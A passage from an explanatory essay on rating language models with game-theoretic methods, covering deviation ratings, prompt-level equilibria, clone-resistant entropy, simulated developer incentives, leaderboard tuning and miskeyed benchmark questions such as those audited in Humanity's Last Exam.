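In the invented example from the first section, if the model players choose different models, the task player earns 2 on email, 6 on coding, 2 on long documents and 30 on logic puzzles. If they choose the same model, the task player earns nothing.

The task player now gains nothing from a task that every model fails, just as it gains nothing from one that every model passes. If both models' scores on puzzles fell by 20 points, the payoffs would stay the same, whereas Nash averaging would rate both models 20 points lower.

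The new payoff makes the game harder to solve. The task player has the same interest as whichever model player is winning, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Such games can have many Nash equilibria that lead to different ratings, and there is no known efficient way to find one in general.

### Coarse correlated equilibria

Marris and colleagues avoid this problem by using a looser kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. An imaginary referee picks a task and, at the same time, a model for each model player, using probabilities that everyone knows. Before the referee picks, each player can agree to follow the referee or commit to one fixed choice, such as model A. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by committing to a fixed choice.

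Players choose independently in a Nash equilibrium, but in a coarse correlated equilibrium the referee can match models to tasks, for instance by pairing model A with coding tasks and model B with puzzles. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so at least one coarse correlated equilibrium always exists. A mixture of two coarse correlated equilibria is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so standard optimisation software can search the set efficiently.

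A player's deviation gain for a choice is how much the player would gain on average by committing to it. If the referee picks models i and k and task j with probability σ(i, k, j), the first player's deviation gain for model m is

Σ σ(i, k, j) × [(S_mj − S_kj) − (S_ij − S_kj)]

summed over all combinations. The opponent's score S_kj cancels, which leaves

Σ σ(i, k, j) × (S_mj − S_ij)

The first player's gain from switching to model m is m's average score on the tasks the referee picks, minus the average score of the models the referee assigns to that player. Model m's deviation rating is this gain at the equilibrium the algorithm selects. No gain can be above zero at an equilibrium, so the best possible rating is 0.

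The average score of the assigned models is the same for every model m, so it doesn't affect the order. Deviation ratings therefore rank models by their average score, weighting each task by the probability that the referee picks it.

### How the algorithm chooses the ratings

The algorithm looks for the strictest equilibrium, the one in which players lose the most by ignoring the referee:

1. Find the probabilities that make the largest deviation gain, across all players and choices, as small as possible.
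2. Freeze the gains that can't go any lower. These are the ratings of the corresponding models or tasks.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices, keeping the frozen gains where they are.
4. Stop when every model and task has a rating.

Each round freezes at least one gain, so the number of rounds can't exceed the total number of choices open to the players. Marris and colleagues prove that the resulting ratings have these properties:

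- They always exist, and there is only one set of them.
- A model that scores at least as well as another on every task gets a rating at least as high.
- Adding copies of a model or task changes nothing (clone invariance).
- If a new model's results are a blend of existing models' results, its rating is the same blend of their ratings.
- Adding the same number of points to every model's score on a task changes nothing.
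- In a two-player zero-sum game, the ratings match Nash averaging apart from a constant.

The last property holds only if the equilibrium task weights are unique. In the previous section's example, where three models scored (5, 5), (4, 0) and (0, 4) on two tasks, copying a task changed the weaker models' ratings under Nash averaging. The new method, deviation ratings, fixes this by giving both weaker models −3 with or without the copy.

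The proof of uniqueness covers the ratings but not the referee's probabilities. Several sets of probabilities can produce the same ratings, so two correct programs could report different task weights. For example, if a task has an exact copy, any split of their combined weight between the two gives the same ratings.

The case for the method rests mostly on these proofs. Marris and colleagues say that no general measure of a rating's quality exists, and that inventing one can be circular. But an evaluator could test whether deviation ratings are useful, for example by checking whether they predict which models people choose for their own work. The Diplomacy study in the previous section ran a similar test of how well ratings predicted the results of other games.

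### Working through the example

The invented example is small enough to solve by hand. In the first round, the largest gain can't go below zero, because no task has a wider gap than puzzles. If the referee assigned different models on another task, the task player would gain by switching to puzzles. The algorithm therefore gives puzzles a rating of 0, and from then on the referee assigns different models only on puzzles.

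The second round has to keep three gains low at once. Two are the model players' gains from always choosing A and from always choosing B. The third is the task player's gain from always choosing coding, the task with the next-widest gap. The best solution makes all three gains equal.

| First player | Second player | Task | Probability |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | A | Coding | 65/78 |
| B | B | Logic puzzles | 3/78 |
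| A | B | Logic puzzles | 5/78 |
| B | A | Logic puzzles | 5/78 |

If the first player always chose A, the result would change only when the referee had assigned B, which happens 8 times in 78. Each time the player would lose 30 points, for an average of −240/78, or about −3.08.

A first player who always chose B would lose 6 points in 65 of the 78 cases and gain 30 points in 5. The average is (−390 + 150)/78 = −240/78, or −3.08, the same as for model A.

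The task player earns 30 points in 10 of 78 cases by following the referee, an average of 300/78. Always choosing coding would earn an average of 60/78, which is 240/78 less. Always choosing email, or always choosing long documents, would earn 20/78, which is 280/78 less. The algorithm freezes the gains for these last two choices in its final round.

| Task | Share of use | A minus B | Equilibrium weight | Task's own rating |
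|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email | 60% | +2 | 0 | −3.59 |
| Coding | 25% | +6 | 5/6 | −3.08 |
| Long documents | 10% | −2 | 0 | −3.59 |
| Logic puzzles | 5% | −30 | 1/6 | 0 |

With these weights, A averages 5/6 × 80 + 1/6 × 20 = 70, and B averages 5/6 × 74 + 1/6 × 50 = 70. The models the referee assigns to the first player average 73.08, because the referee tends to assign A on coding and B on puzzles. A rating of −3.08 therefore means that using one model for everything scores 3.08 points lower than following the referee's matching.

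Coding has five times the weight of puzzles, even though puzzles separate the models best and have the highest task rating. A's biggest lead, in coding, is a fifth of B's biggest lead, in puzzles, so coding needs five times the weight for the two leads to balance. This is an improvement on weighting by spread, which gave puzzles 75% of the weight and B a lead of 21.6 points.

But the equilibrium gives no weight to email and long documents, which make up 70% of use. Coding and puzzles happen to have the same five-to-one ratio in actual use, so the differences between the models on those tasks cancel out in the use-weighted average too. A's one-point lead in that average comes entirely from email and long documents.

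Results on email could change a lot without affecting the ratings. If A scored 99 on email instead of 96, its use-weighted lead would grow to 2.8 points. If A scored 91, B would lead by 2 points. In either case, both models would have a deviation rating of −3.08.

A model can also lose sole first place by improving. Suppose B scored 30 on puzzles instead of 50, so that its lead there was 10 points. Solving the game again gives B a rating of −1.6 and A a rating of −2.0, which puts B first on its own. If B then improves to 50 on puzzles and no other score changes, it falls back into a tie with A.

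This happens because the referee's probabilities change along with the scores. The proved properties don't rule it out, since they guarantee the order only when one model is at least as good as the other on every task. Marking the puzzles out of 100 points instead of a third of that would have the same effect, so the scores on different tasks still need a common scale.

Two models' ratings can also tie when their results are very lopsided. Suppose A leads only on coding, by a tenth of a point, and the models score the same on email. Their ratings still tie, but without that tenth of a point, B's rating would be 0 and A's would be −30.

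### Four models tied on LiveBench

Marris and colleagues originally had Chatbot Arena in mind, but their method needs a result for every model on every task, and each Arena prompt has answers from only two models. They used LiveBench instead, with results for 18 tasks from August 2024.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. The researchers split each model's rating into contributions from individual tasks. Claude's strength was a coding test, Gemini's was summarising, and GPT-4o's was Connections, a word-grouping puzzle. Llama's was in a category labelled "other", which appears to combine the remaining tasks.

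In the invented example, the same calculation shows how two models with equal ratings can differ:

| Model | Contribution of coding | Contribution of puzzles | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | −3.08 | −3.08 |
| B | −5.00 | +1.92 | −3.08 |

A loses nothing on coding because the referee always assigns A to coding tasks. Its whole rating comes from puzzles, where it is weak. B loses on coding and recovers part of that loss on puzzles. A buyer would learn more from these contributions than from the tied ratings.

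Marris and colleagues say the scheme emphasises tasks that separate the top models especially well, which they consider useful for developing evaluation datasets. I find this use more convincing than the ranking. Someone revising a benchmark could see which tasks still distinguish the leading models and which models each task favours. A simple measure of spread might select several tasks that all favour the same model, but the equilibrium in the example includes coding as well as puzzles, even though A's lead on coding is much smaller than B's lead on puzzles.

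The researchers think the four-way tie matches how people read such results, because if each model has a different strength, nobody can say which is best without further assumptions. That is reasonable when nothing is known about the user. But the equilibrium's task weights are themselves an assumption about what matters, which is hard to notice because the weights come out of the calculation.

A comparison of 20 players on Atari games shows the effect of rewarding gaps between scores instead of low scores. The researchers first rescaled the scores on each Atari game to run from 0 to 1. In the two-player rating game, where the task player wants low scores, four programs tied for first. In the three-player version, which rewards gaps, MuZero, Agent57 and a version of R2D2 tied for first. Each was far ahead of the other leaders on at least one Atari game, as Agent57 was on Pitfall.

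The human player came 18th by plain average but 7th in the three-player rating game. Marris and colleagues explain that people still do fairly well on some games that programs struggle with, while an average gives more influence to the many games that reward fast reflexes. They say the three-player version rates players on tasks that are hard but solvable. In this case, the new payoff changed the tie for first place only a little.

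### Kings, rebels and prompts

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to individual prompts. Its game has a prompt player and two model players, called the king and the rebel. On each prompt, a judge compares the king's model with the rebel's, and the king receives −1, −½, 0, ½ or 1, from a clear loss to a clear win. The prompt player receives the absolute value of that score, so it gets 1 for a clear result in either direction and 0 for a draw.

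The rebel normally receives the opposite of the king's payoff, but receives −1 if it chooses the same model as the king. This rule stops both players from settling on one strong model, which would leave the prompt player nothing to separate. In the worked example above, which lacks this rule, the referee assigns both players the same model 87% of the time.

A model's rating is how much the king would gain over the equilibrium payoff by always choosing that model. Liu and colleagues calculate this rating for a Nash equilibrium and for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Unlike the algorithm for deviation ratings, their method has to select one of many equilibria.

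The main test had at least 80 Nash equilibria in which every player makes a single fixed choice, each using one of five prompts. This can happen when one model clearly beats all the others on a prompt, because the prompt player then can't find a better prompt and the rebel player has no model that can beat the king's. On one request for a small Python function, the king player's model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 1.5 Pro. An evaluator who happened to pick that equilibrium would rate every model on that request alone.

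Liu and colleagues therefore start with players who choose almost at random and gradually make them more responsive to payoffs, following the equilibrium as it changes. The usual starting point gives every choice the same probability. If the choices are A and B, adding two more copies of B raises the combined starting probability of B and its copies from a half to three quarters, and the process might then end at a different equilibrium.

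### Affinity entropy

To prevent this, the researchers introduce affinity entropy, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over choices that are really different. They first calculate the similarity of each pair of choices from the average squared difference in the player's payoffs. Identical payoffs give a similarity of 1, and larger differences give values closer to 0.

With exact copies and the setting used in the tests, affinity entropy simplifies to

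H = 1 − Σ X_c²

where X_c is the total probability of choice c and all its copies. For A and three copies of B, equal probabilities for all four give 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375. Giving A a half and the three copies of B a half between them gives 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the highest possible value. The process therefore starts from the same point with or without the copies.

The measure uses only payoffs, and the prompt player earns the same amount whichever model wins. In the invented example, email favours A by 2 points and long documents favour B by 2, so the two tasks would count as copies of each other despite their different content. Exact matches like this are probably rare with 17 models and hundreds of prompts.

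### Adding copies to Arena-Hard

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, the benchmark that BenchBuilder produced, with answers from 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on every prompt, four times with the answers in each order. A complete table therefore took 544,000 judgments, which makes the method hard to use on larger sets of prompts.

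The researchers then tried to lower Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating by adding up to 500 copies of prompts on which it did badly. They picked the prompts at random, but a prompt where Gemini's average payoff was −0.5 was about 150 times as likely to be copied as one where it was 0.

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first under Elo before the attack but had fallen well down the ranking by the time there were 250 copies. It stayed first under both equilibrium ratings, even with 500 copies. The rankings changed when Liu and colleagues used ordinary entropy to select the equilibria, so the result depended on using affinity entropy.

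This is good evidence that the program behaves as expected from the theory. It doesn't show that the ratings are safe from every kind of manipulation, because an attacker could write new prompts instead of copying old ones. In the invented example, adding a poetry task on which A scored 19 and B scored 10 would reduce coding's weight in the equilibrium to zero and give poetry 77% of the weight. A and B would still tie, at −4.04.

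Real benchmarks also contain many near-copies, such as the same question in slightly different words. In *Spectral Ratings*, Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026) found 212 exact copies among 14,042 MMLU questions, from 106 questions that each appeared twice. The number rose to 740 when they also counted questions with unusually similar meanings. A model may answer one version correctly and another incorrectly. The payoffs for the two versions then differ, so the guarantee of clone invariance doesn't apply.

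Liu and colleagues tested this by adding up to 1,000 near-copies whose payoffs differed from the originals by random amounts of up to 0.01. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, while Elo was again badly skewed. Affinity entropy probably contributed little to this stability, which more likely came from the game itself. At the setting the researchers report, noise of that size gives a near-copy a similarity of less than 0.001 to its original, so the formula treats the two as almost completely different.

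Kaisers and colleagues, three of whom helped develop both game-based methods, warn that such methods may treat noisy versions of one prompt as separate strategies. Their method uses an embedding model to compare the text of the prompts and gives less weight to prompts that resemble many others. This can detect a reworded question regardless of how the models answer, but the weights depend on how well the embedding model measures similarity.

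### A few prompts and one judge

Liu and colleagues found that a small subset of prompts heavily influenced the ratings. These prompts separated the models the king and rebel chose most often, mostly the strongest ones. Prompts with low ratings usually did not separate the strong models, even if they separated weaker ones.

A prompt's rating measures how well it separates the models, while its weight measures how much it affects the ranking. Exact copies of a prompt all have the same rating, because each separates the models equally well, but they share their weight. In the version with 250 added copies, many copied prompts had high ratings and low weights. The ratings are therefore better for finding good test prompts, as long as duplicates are then removed, and the weights are better for checking what determined the ranking.

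Concentrating the weight on a few prompts also makes each judgment on them more important. Gemini 1.5 Pro made every judgment and also ranked first. Language models sometimes prefer their own answers, so Liu and colleagues say that the ranking should not be taken as an objective assessment. Making eight judgments per comparison reduces random variation and the effect of answer order, but it can't remove a consistent preference. If that preference affects every prompt, changing the prompt weights can't remove it either.

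The test with added copies is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same judge for the rankings before and after the attack. Even with a biased judge, the test can show that a method ignores copies. To find out which model was best, the researchers would have needed human votes or judges from several developers.

The result also depended on the kind of equilibrium. With the same judgments, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first alone under the Nash equilibrium but tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo under the coarse correlated equilibrium.

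Liu and colleagues defend their choice of Nash equilibrium by comparing it with 127 others that gave different ratings. They calculated how well the players would do if each expected the others to follow a different equilibrium, and theirs had the highest total payoff. This is a sensible reason to prefer one equilibrium when people have to coordinate, such as drivers choosing a side of the road. But benchmark prompts don't have to coordinate with models, and a low risk of failed coordination doesn't show that the selected prompts matter to users.

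### What a tie or a rank tells a user

Models that tie for first place under these schemes have the same average score under the equilibrium's task weights, but they may not perform equally well. In the worked example, that average is 70 for both models, even though one leads by 6 points on coding and the other by 30 on puzzles. Ties also occur when statistical uncertainty is too large for the data to separate the models, but a tie in deviation ratings can remain however many items the evaluator adds.

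The tied models may still make a useful shortlist. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers a user who tries a leaderboard's top three models to find one they like. A single quality score assumes that the chance of one model beating another doesn't depend on who is asking, so the top three may all suit the same majority. Models with different strengths give other users a better chance of finding one they like. The four tied models on LiveBench do have different strengths, but on tasks that the equilibrium emphasised, so a model that is best at an everyday task by 2 points could be missing from the shortlist.

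An evaluator who knows which groups the users belong to can protect them more directly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) warns that maximal lotteries, the voting method in the previous section that gives each winning model a probability, can be sensitive to changes in the mix of prompts or in the people who judge the answers. Its alternative chooses the probabilities that give the worst-served group the highest possible win rate. The evaluator needs separate results for each group, but states openly whom the rating should protect.

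A clear rank is only slightly more informative than a tie. If one model is at least as good as another on every task, deviation ratings never rank it lower, but neither does a plain average. If each model leads on some tasks, their order depends on the equilibrium weights, so a user needs to see those weights before relying on the order.

A buyer can make the idea behind deviation ratings more useful by replacing the equilibrium weights with weights based on their own use. In the invented example, using the better model for each task would give a use-weighted average of 0.60 × 96 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.10 × 62 + 0.05 × 50 = 86.3. Using A for everything gives 84.6, a loss of 1.7 points, and using B for everything gives 83.6, a loss of 2.7. The buyer can use these figures to choose a model and to see how much they might gain by paying for both.

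## What rewarding separation does to later models and prompts

Developers try to raise their models' ratings, and evaluators then look for new prompts on which the new models differ. Several times in 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis replaced tasks that the leading models had mastered. The two responses can reinforce each other. If coding separates the models best, a scheme that rewards separation gives coding more influence on the ratings, developers work harder on coding, and the next set of prompts may contain even more coding.

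### A simulation of the loop

Nobody can rerun the development of real language models under a different rating scheme, so Liu and colleagues simulated it. They describe each model as a set of skill levels and each prompt as a mix of skills whose shares add up to 100%, such as 70% coding and 30% writing. Improving one skill does not affect the others. A model's score on a prompt is the average of its skill levels, weighted by the prompt's shares. A prompt's separability is the average score gap across all pairs of models.

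The simulation starts with random prompts and models and then repeats these steps:

1. The program generates 64 random prompts and adds the one with the highest separability.
2. It builds candidate models from zero by adding random bundles of improvements.
3. When one of the candidates has a higher rating than every existing model, the program adds it to the pool.

Liu and colleagues ran 32 trials and compared this process with one that skips the first step and keeps the original prompts. They measured breadth by skill entropy, which is

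H = −Σ s_k log s_k

where s_k is the share of skill k in the average model or the average prompt. With four equally strong skills and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 2. If one skill makes up 70% and the others 10% each, it is 1.36, and if there is only one skill, it is 0.

When Elo ratings decided which models entered the pool, the models' skill entropy fell steadily even though the prompts stayed the same. The models improved most on the skills that were common in the original prompts. Adding prompts with high separability made the models' entropy fall further, and the prompts became narrower too.

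### Why average separability narrows the skills

In this simulation, a model's Elo rating depends on its average lead over the other models across all prompts. If coding makes up 60% of the average prompt, one extra point of coding skill raises a model's average score by 0.6, while one extra point of writing skill raises it by 0.4. A developer who wants a higher rating therefore gains most by improving the skill that is already most common in the prompts.

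An invented example with three models shows what happens when the evaluator also selects for separability.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model X | 1 | 3 |
| Model Y | 9 | 4 |
| Model Z | 8 | 6 |
| **Average gap, all pairs** | **5.3** | **2.0** |
| **Gap between Y and Z** | **1** | **2** |

A pure coding prompt has a separability of 5.3 and a pure writing prompt has 2.0. A prompt that is half coding and half writing has only 3.3, partly because Y's lead over Z in coding offsets its deficit in writing. No mixed prompt can have a higher separability than the best single-skill prompt, because the gap on a mixed prompt is never larger than the weighted average of the gaps on its parts. An evaluator who wants the highest separability will therefore add pure coding prompts.

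If ten prompts average 60% coding, adding five pure coding prompts raises the average to 73%. A point of coding skill is now worth 0.73 instead of 0.6. Suppose the next developer's model matches Z in writing and reaches 11 in coding. The average gap among the four models is then 5.2 in coding and 1.8 in writing, so the evaluator adds more coding prompts and the process continues.

### Separating the strongest models

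Liu and colleagues also ran the simulation with their equilibrium ratings, which reward a prompt for separating the models that the players choose at equilibrium. This time, skill entropy did not collapse. Successive models focused on different skills, and the prompts stayed varied.

The table shows how this can happen. Most of the average gap in coding comes from X, which is worse than both Y and Z at everything, so a player who wants to win has no reason to choose it. The gap between Y and Z is wider in writing, so an evaluator who only wants to separate those two would add writing prompts, which would encourage developers to improve their models' writing. Once the leading models wrote equally well, some other skill would separate them better. In the simulation, the models' focus moved between skills when the equilibrium weights moved between prompts.

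Whether rewarding separation makes models narrower therefore depends on which models the evaluator tries to separate and how the rating averages their results. Evaluators can use part of this idea without solving a game by measuring gaps only among leading models. For example, Hudson's spread weights use the ten highest recent scores on each benchmark. But this alone would not stop Elo from favouring whichever skill is most common in the prompts.

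The simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better prompts, because the equilibrium version also changed how the program rated models. A version with Elo ratings for models and equilibrium ratings for prompts would help separate the two effects.

Skill entropy is also a limited measure of breadth. Liu and colleagues calculate it for the average model, so a pool of one pure coder and one pure writer can have the same entropy as a pool of two all-rounders, a difference that matters to someone who will use only one model. Entropy doesn't measure quality either. A model with levels of 12 in coding and 6 in writing has a lower entropy (0.92) than a model with levels of 5 in both (1), even though the first model is better at both skills.

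### Using ratings to select game strategies

Marris and colleagues tested whether deviation ratings, their own equilibrium method, are a better guide to improvement than plain averages. They used strategies for two games from OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games. One was three-player Kuhn poker, a very simple card game in which one player's gain is always a loss for the others. The other was Sheriff, a negotiation game with bribes, in which the players' interests are only partly opposed.

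Each player started with eight random strategies. In every round, the program rated the strategies against one another and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. The researchers then calculated how much the players could gain by switching from the strategies in the pool to any others the game allows. A smaller gain means the pool is closer to an equilibrium of the whole game.

In poker, this gain fell whether the program used deviation ratings or average payoffs, but in Sheriff it fell only with deviation ratings. The strategies' average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both methods. Marris and colleagues say there is no theoretical reason to expect them to rise.

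The simulation only weakly supports using deviation ratings to guide the development of language models. The results favoured deviation ratings in only one of the two games, and the measure of success is closely related to the quantity that these ratings minimise. The simulation also had no task player who earned more by separating strategies, so it provides little evidence about the effects of rewarding separation.

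### From simulated developers to real ones

Real skills are rarely independent. Suppose every point a developer adds to coding also adds half a point to writing. If Z's developer adds three points of coding, Z's coding rises from 8 to 11 and its writing from 6 to 7.5, so coding's share of its total skill rises from 57% to 59%. If the skills were independent, that share would rise to 65%. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on skills tending to rise together. The more they do, the less a narrow set of prompts will concentrate models' skill in a few areas.

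The simulated evaluator is also unusual in selecting prompts only for separability. Liu and colleagues say their measure of separability is consistent with how Arena-Hard's prompts were chosen, but BenchBuilder chose those prompts for other qualities and spread them over many topics, so no single topic could dominate.

Simulated developers can choose among random improvements in any skill and keep adding them for free until they reach first place. Real developers have limited budgets and different strengths. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyse a contest in which each developer maximises its average win rate minus the cost of its investment. They prove that developers who are similarly good at turning investment into skill can end up with similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise.

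In one of their examples, two skills have equal weight and each developer is four times as productive as its rival in one of them. At equilibrium, each invests one unit in its stronger skill and nothing in the other. A little more investment in the stronger skill would raise a developer's win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost. In the weaker skill, the gain would be only 1/36 per unit. Even if the evaluator moved all the weight to the weaker skill and the rival kept its investment the same, the developer would only break even by investing there. A change in the rating may therefore have little effect on a developer who finds the rewarded skill expensive to improve.

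Developers' incentives also depend on how the reward changes as a model improves. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, every added point of coding is worth the same. In a Bradley-Terry contest, a small improvement raises the chance of winning nearly three times as much when two models are evenly matched as when the improving model already wins 90% of the time, so a developer who is far ahead in coding has a reason to work on something else.

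Raman and colleagues also examined Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Developers improved more in categories where they were further behind. Each additional 10 points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The researchers accounted for differences between developers and categories and found that measurement noise alone did not explain the pattern. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models, averaged across categories, shrank by 53%.

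In the simulation, a new model can extend the lead in coding and so make coding prompts separate the models even better. Other developers would counteract this loop by catching up in this way, because coding would then separate the models less and the evaluator would have a reason to choose another skill.

The Arena data also showed little sign that developers were all converging on the same mix of strengths. Some developers' models kept the same strengths or weaknesses for years. For example, Cohere's models consistently did better in creative writing than their overall ratings would predict. The typical size of these differences grew and then shrank.

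But the Arena data could not reveal a narrowing that affected every developer equally. Ratings within a category only compare models with one another, and Raman and colleagues subtract each category's average before comparing developers' strengths. If all developers neglected writing to the same extent, their relative ratings in writing would stay the same. The simulation by Liu and colleagues predicts this kind of shared shift, so the Arena data neither confirm it nor rule it out.

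### Evidence that developers tune models to leaderboards

Training on leaderboard data can raise a model's results considerably. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a team led by researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
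|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rates come from comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, judged by GPT-4o. Because MMLU scores did not improve, the team concludes that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. However, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so it could easily miss a real improvement in open-ended answers. A better check would use open-ended prompts from a different group of users.

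Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts marked by a language model, while people vote on the live site and keep submitting new prompts. This is a fair limit on the result, but prompts on the live site also repeat. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with recent Arena data has already seen some of the next month's prompts.

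Developers can also tune to the leaderboard by choosing which version of a model to release. The Cohere team counted 27 private Meta models on the Arena between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. To see what a developer might gain, the team submitted two versions of its own Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine other models between them, though each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points.

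The size of this advantage is in dispute. The Cohere team reports inconsistent simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that those figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated that lucky scores add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this effect disappears as new votes come in. Arena also sees helping developers find their best models as a benefit of private testing. But a developer who chooses the version Arena voters like most is still tuning to the leaderboard, even when the difference between versions is real.

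Older comparisons give weaker hints. Marris and colleagues found that ranking Atari-playing programs by average score puts them roughly in order of publication. They suggest this is because researchers are more likely to publish a program that beats the current best average, but steady technical progress would produce the same pattern.

Deliberate cheating can produce much larger gains. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports training versions of T5, an older language model, on public test sets. One version reached 95.2% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the leaderboard the paper used, without a matching gain in general ability. This shows how easily a developer could inflate a score, but not how often developers do so.

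None of these studies compares prompts that separate models well with prompts that don't, so there is no direct evidence that developers tune more to prompts that separate models well. But arithmetic shows that some rating schemes would give them a reason to. In the four-task example from the first section, suppose model A's developer trains it on the long-document questions and raises its score from 60 to 80, but the model doesn't improve outside the test.

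| Rating scheme | B's lead before | B's lead after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spread weights, kept at their old values | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Plain average | 6 | 1 |
| Spread weights, recalculated | 21.6 | 9.6 |

The gap on long documents grows from 2 points to 18, so recalculating the spread weights raises that task's weight from 5% to 32%. A gains from both the higher score and the higher weight. If B's developer then did the same and also reached 80, the gap and the weight would both fall to zero. Recalculated spread weights therefore reward the first developer to tune to a task where the models used to score alike.

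An index publisher could reduce this incentive by setting the weights from one generation of models and keeping them fixed for the next. Until the next revision, tuning a model for a task could raise its score on that task but not the task's weight. The publisher would still need to check whether a new gap between models reflects better performance before letting it raise a task's weight.

Choosing the prompts or the competing models can also change a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that simple, inexpensive manipulations of either kind substantially changed models' rankings in tests on LMArena data. The same tactics could change which gaps between models a separation-based scheme measures, although larger leaderboards would probably be harder to manipulate.

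Keeping questions and weights secret makes deliberate tuning harder, but it may not always bring scores closer to what users need. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six developers who divide limited budgets between research, safety and product work, and who learn from their scores which skills each benchmark rewards. Private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on which skills the hidden weights favoured. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test, not a forecast. The simulation also introduces benchmarks in a preset order, so it doesn't include evaluators who choose new tests for their ability to separate the latest models.

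## Errors and chance differences that look like separation

Two equally capable models can get different scores because a question's official answer is wrong, one model was lucky, or the grader prefers one model's style. In an ordinary benchmark, the sound questions dilute these effects. An evaluator who keeps only questions that are hard or that separate the models throws out many of the sound ones, so faults and luck account for more of the remaining score differences.

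### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are miskeyed, meaning that the official answer is wrong. A model passes 90% of the 950 sound items and none of the miskeyed ones, so it fails 95 sound items and 50 miskeyed ones. If the evaluator keeps only the items that the model failed, the new benchmark has 145 items, and 34% of them are miskeyed. The table shows the results of filtering with weaker and stronger models. The last column is the score of a perfect model, which always gives the true answer.

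| Sound items the filter model passes | Items kept | Miskeyed share | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 1,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% | 66% |
| 98% | 69 | 72% | 28% |

Miskeyed items reduce the measured separation between models if every model fails them. A 10-point gap on the sound items shrinks to 6.6 points on the set of 145. Miskeyed items create false separation when some models match the wrong key because they guessed, made the same mistake as the question's author or saw the key in training. On a miskeyed question with four options, a weak model that guesses passes 25% of the time, while a strong model that knows the true answer always fails. A measure of spread would count this as separation, even though it favours the weaker model.

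### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is especially prone to this problem because it admitted only questions that leading models failed. FutureHouse, which develops AI systems for scientific research, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published literature, using human reviewers and AI analysis. About 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

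Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded with their own audits, which found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25%, close to the FutureHouse figure, if a single dissenting expert counts against an answer. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, several models tried it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections for questions that looked repairable, which produced another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

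The 73% includes questions whose original answers may have been right. Some of the repaired questions seem to have had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and the uncertain ones are questions that the experts couldn't settle either way. The change in models' scores is a better measure of how much the faults mattered. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was faulty. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the faulty ones would make up about a quarter of the total (8.5 divided by 35, the midpoints of the two ranges). Some of the gain could come from the repair process, because the experts could consult models' answers when choosing corrections.

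If every model gained between 7 and 10 points, no gap between two models changed by more than three. Wrong answer keys would then distort the scores much more than the ranking. But a three-point change can still reorder models with similar scores. Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, publishes a leaderboard on which second and sixth place are only 2.2 points apart.

The makers also released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated edition of the exam, in September 2026 after a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts. According to Scale AI, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Replacing easy questions works against the corrections, because the questions that models answer easily are mostly sound. The harder replacements need especially careful checking.

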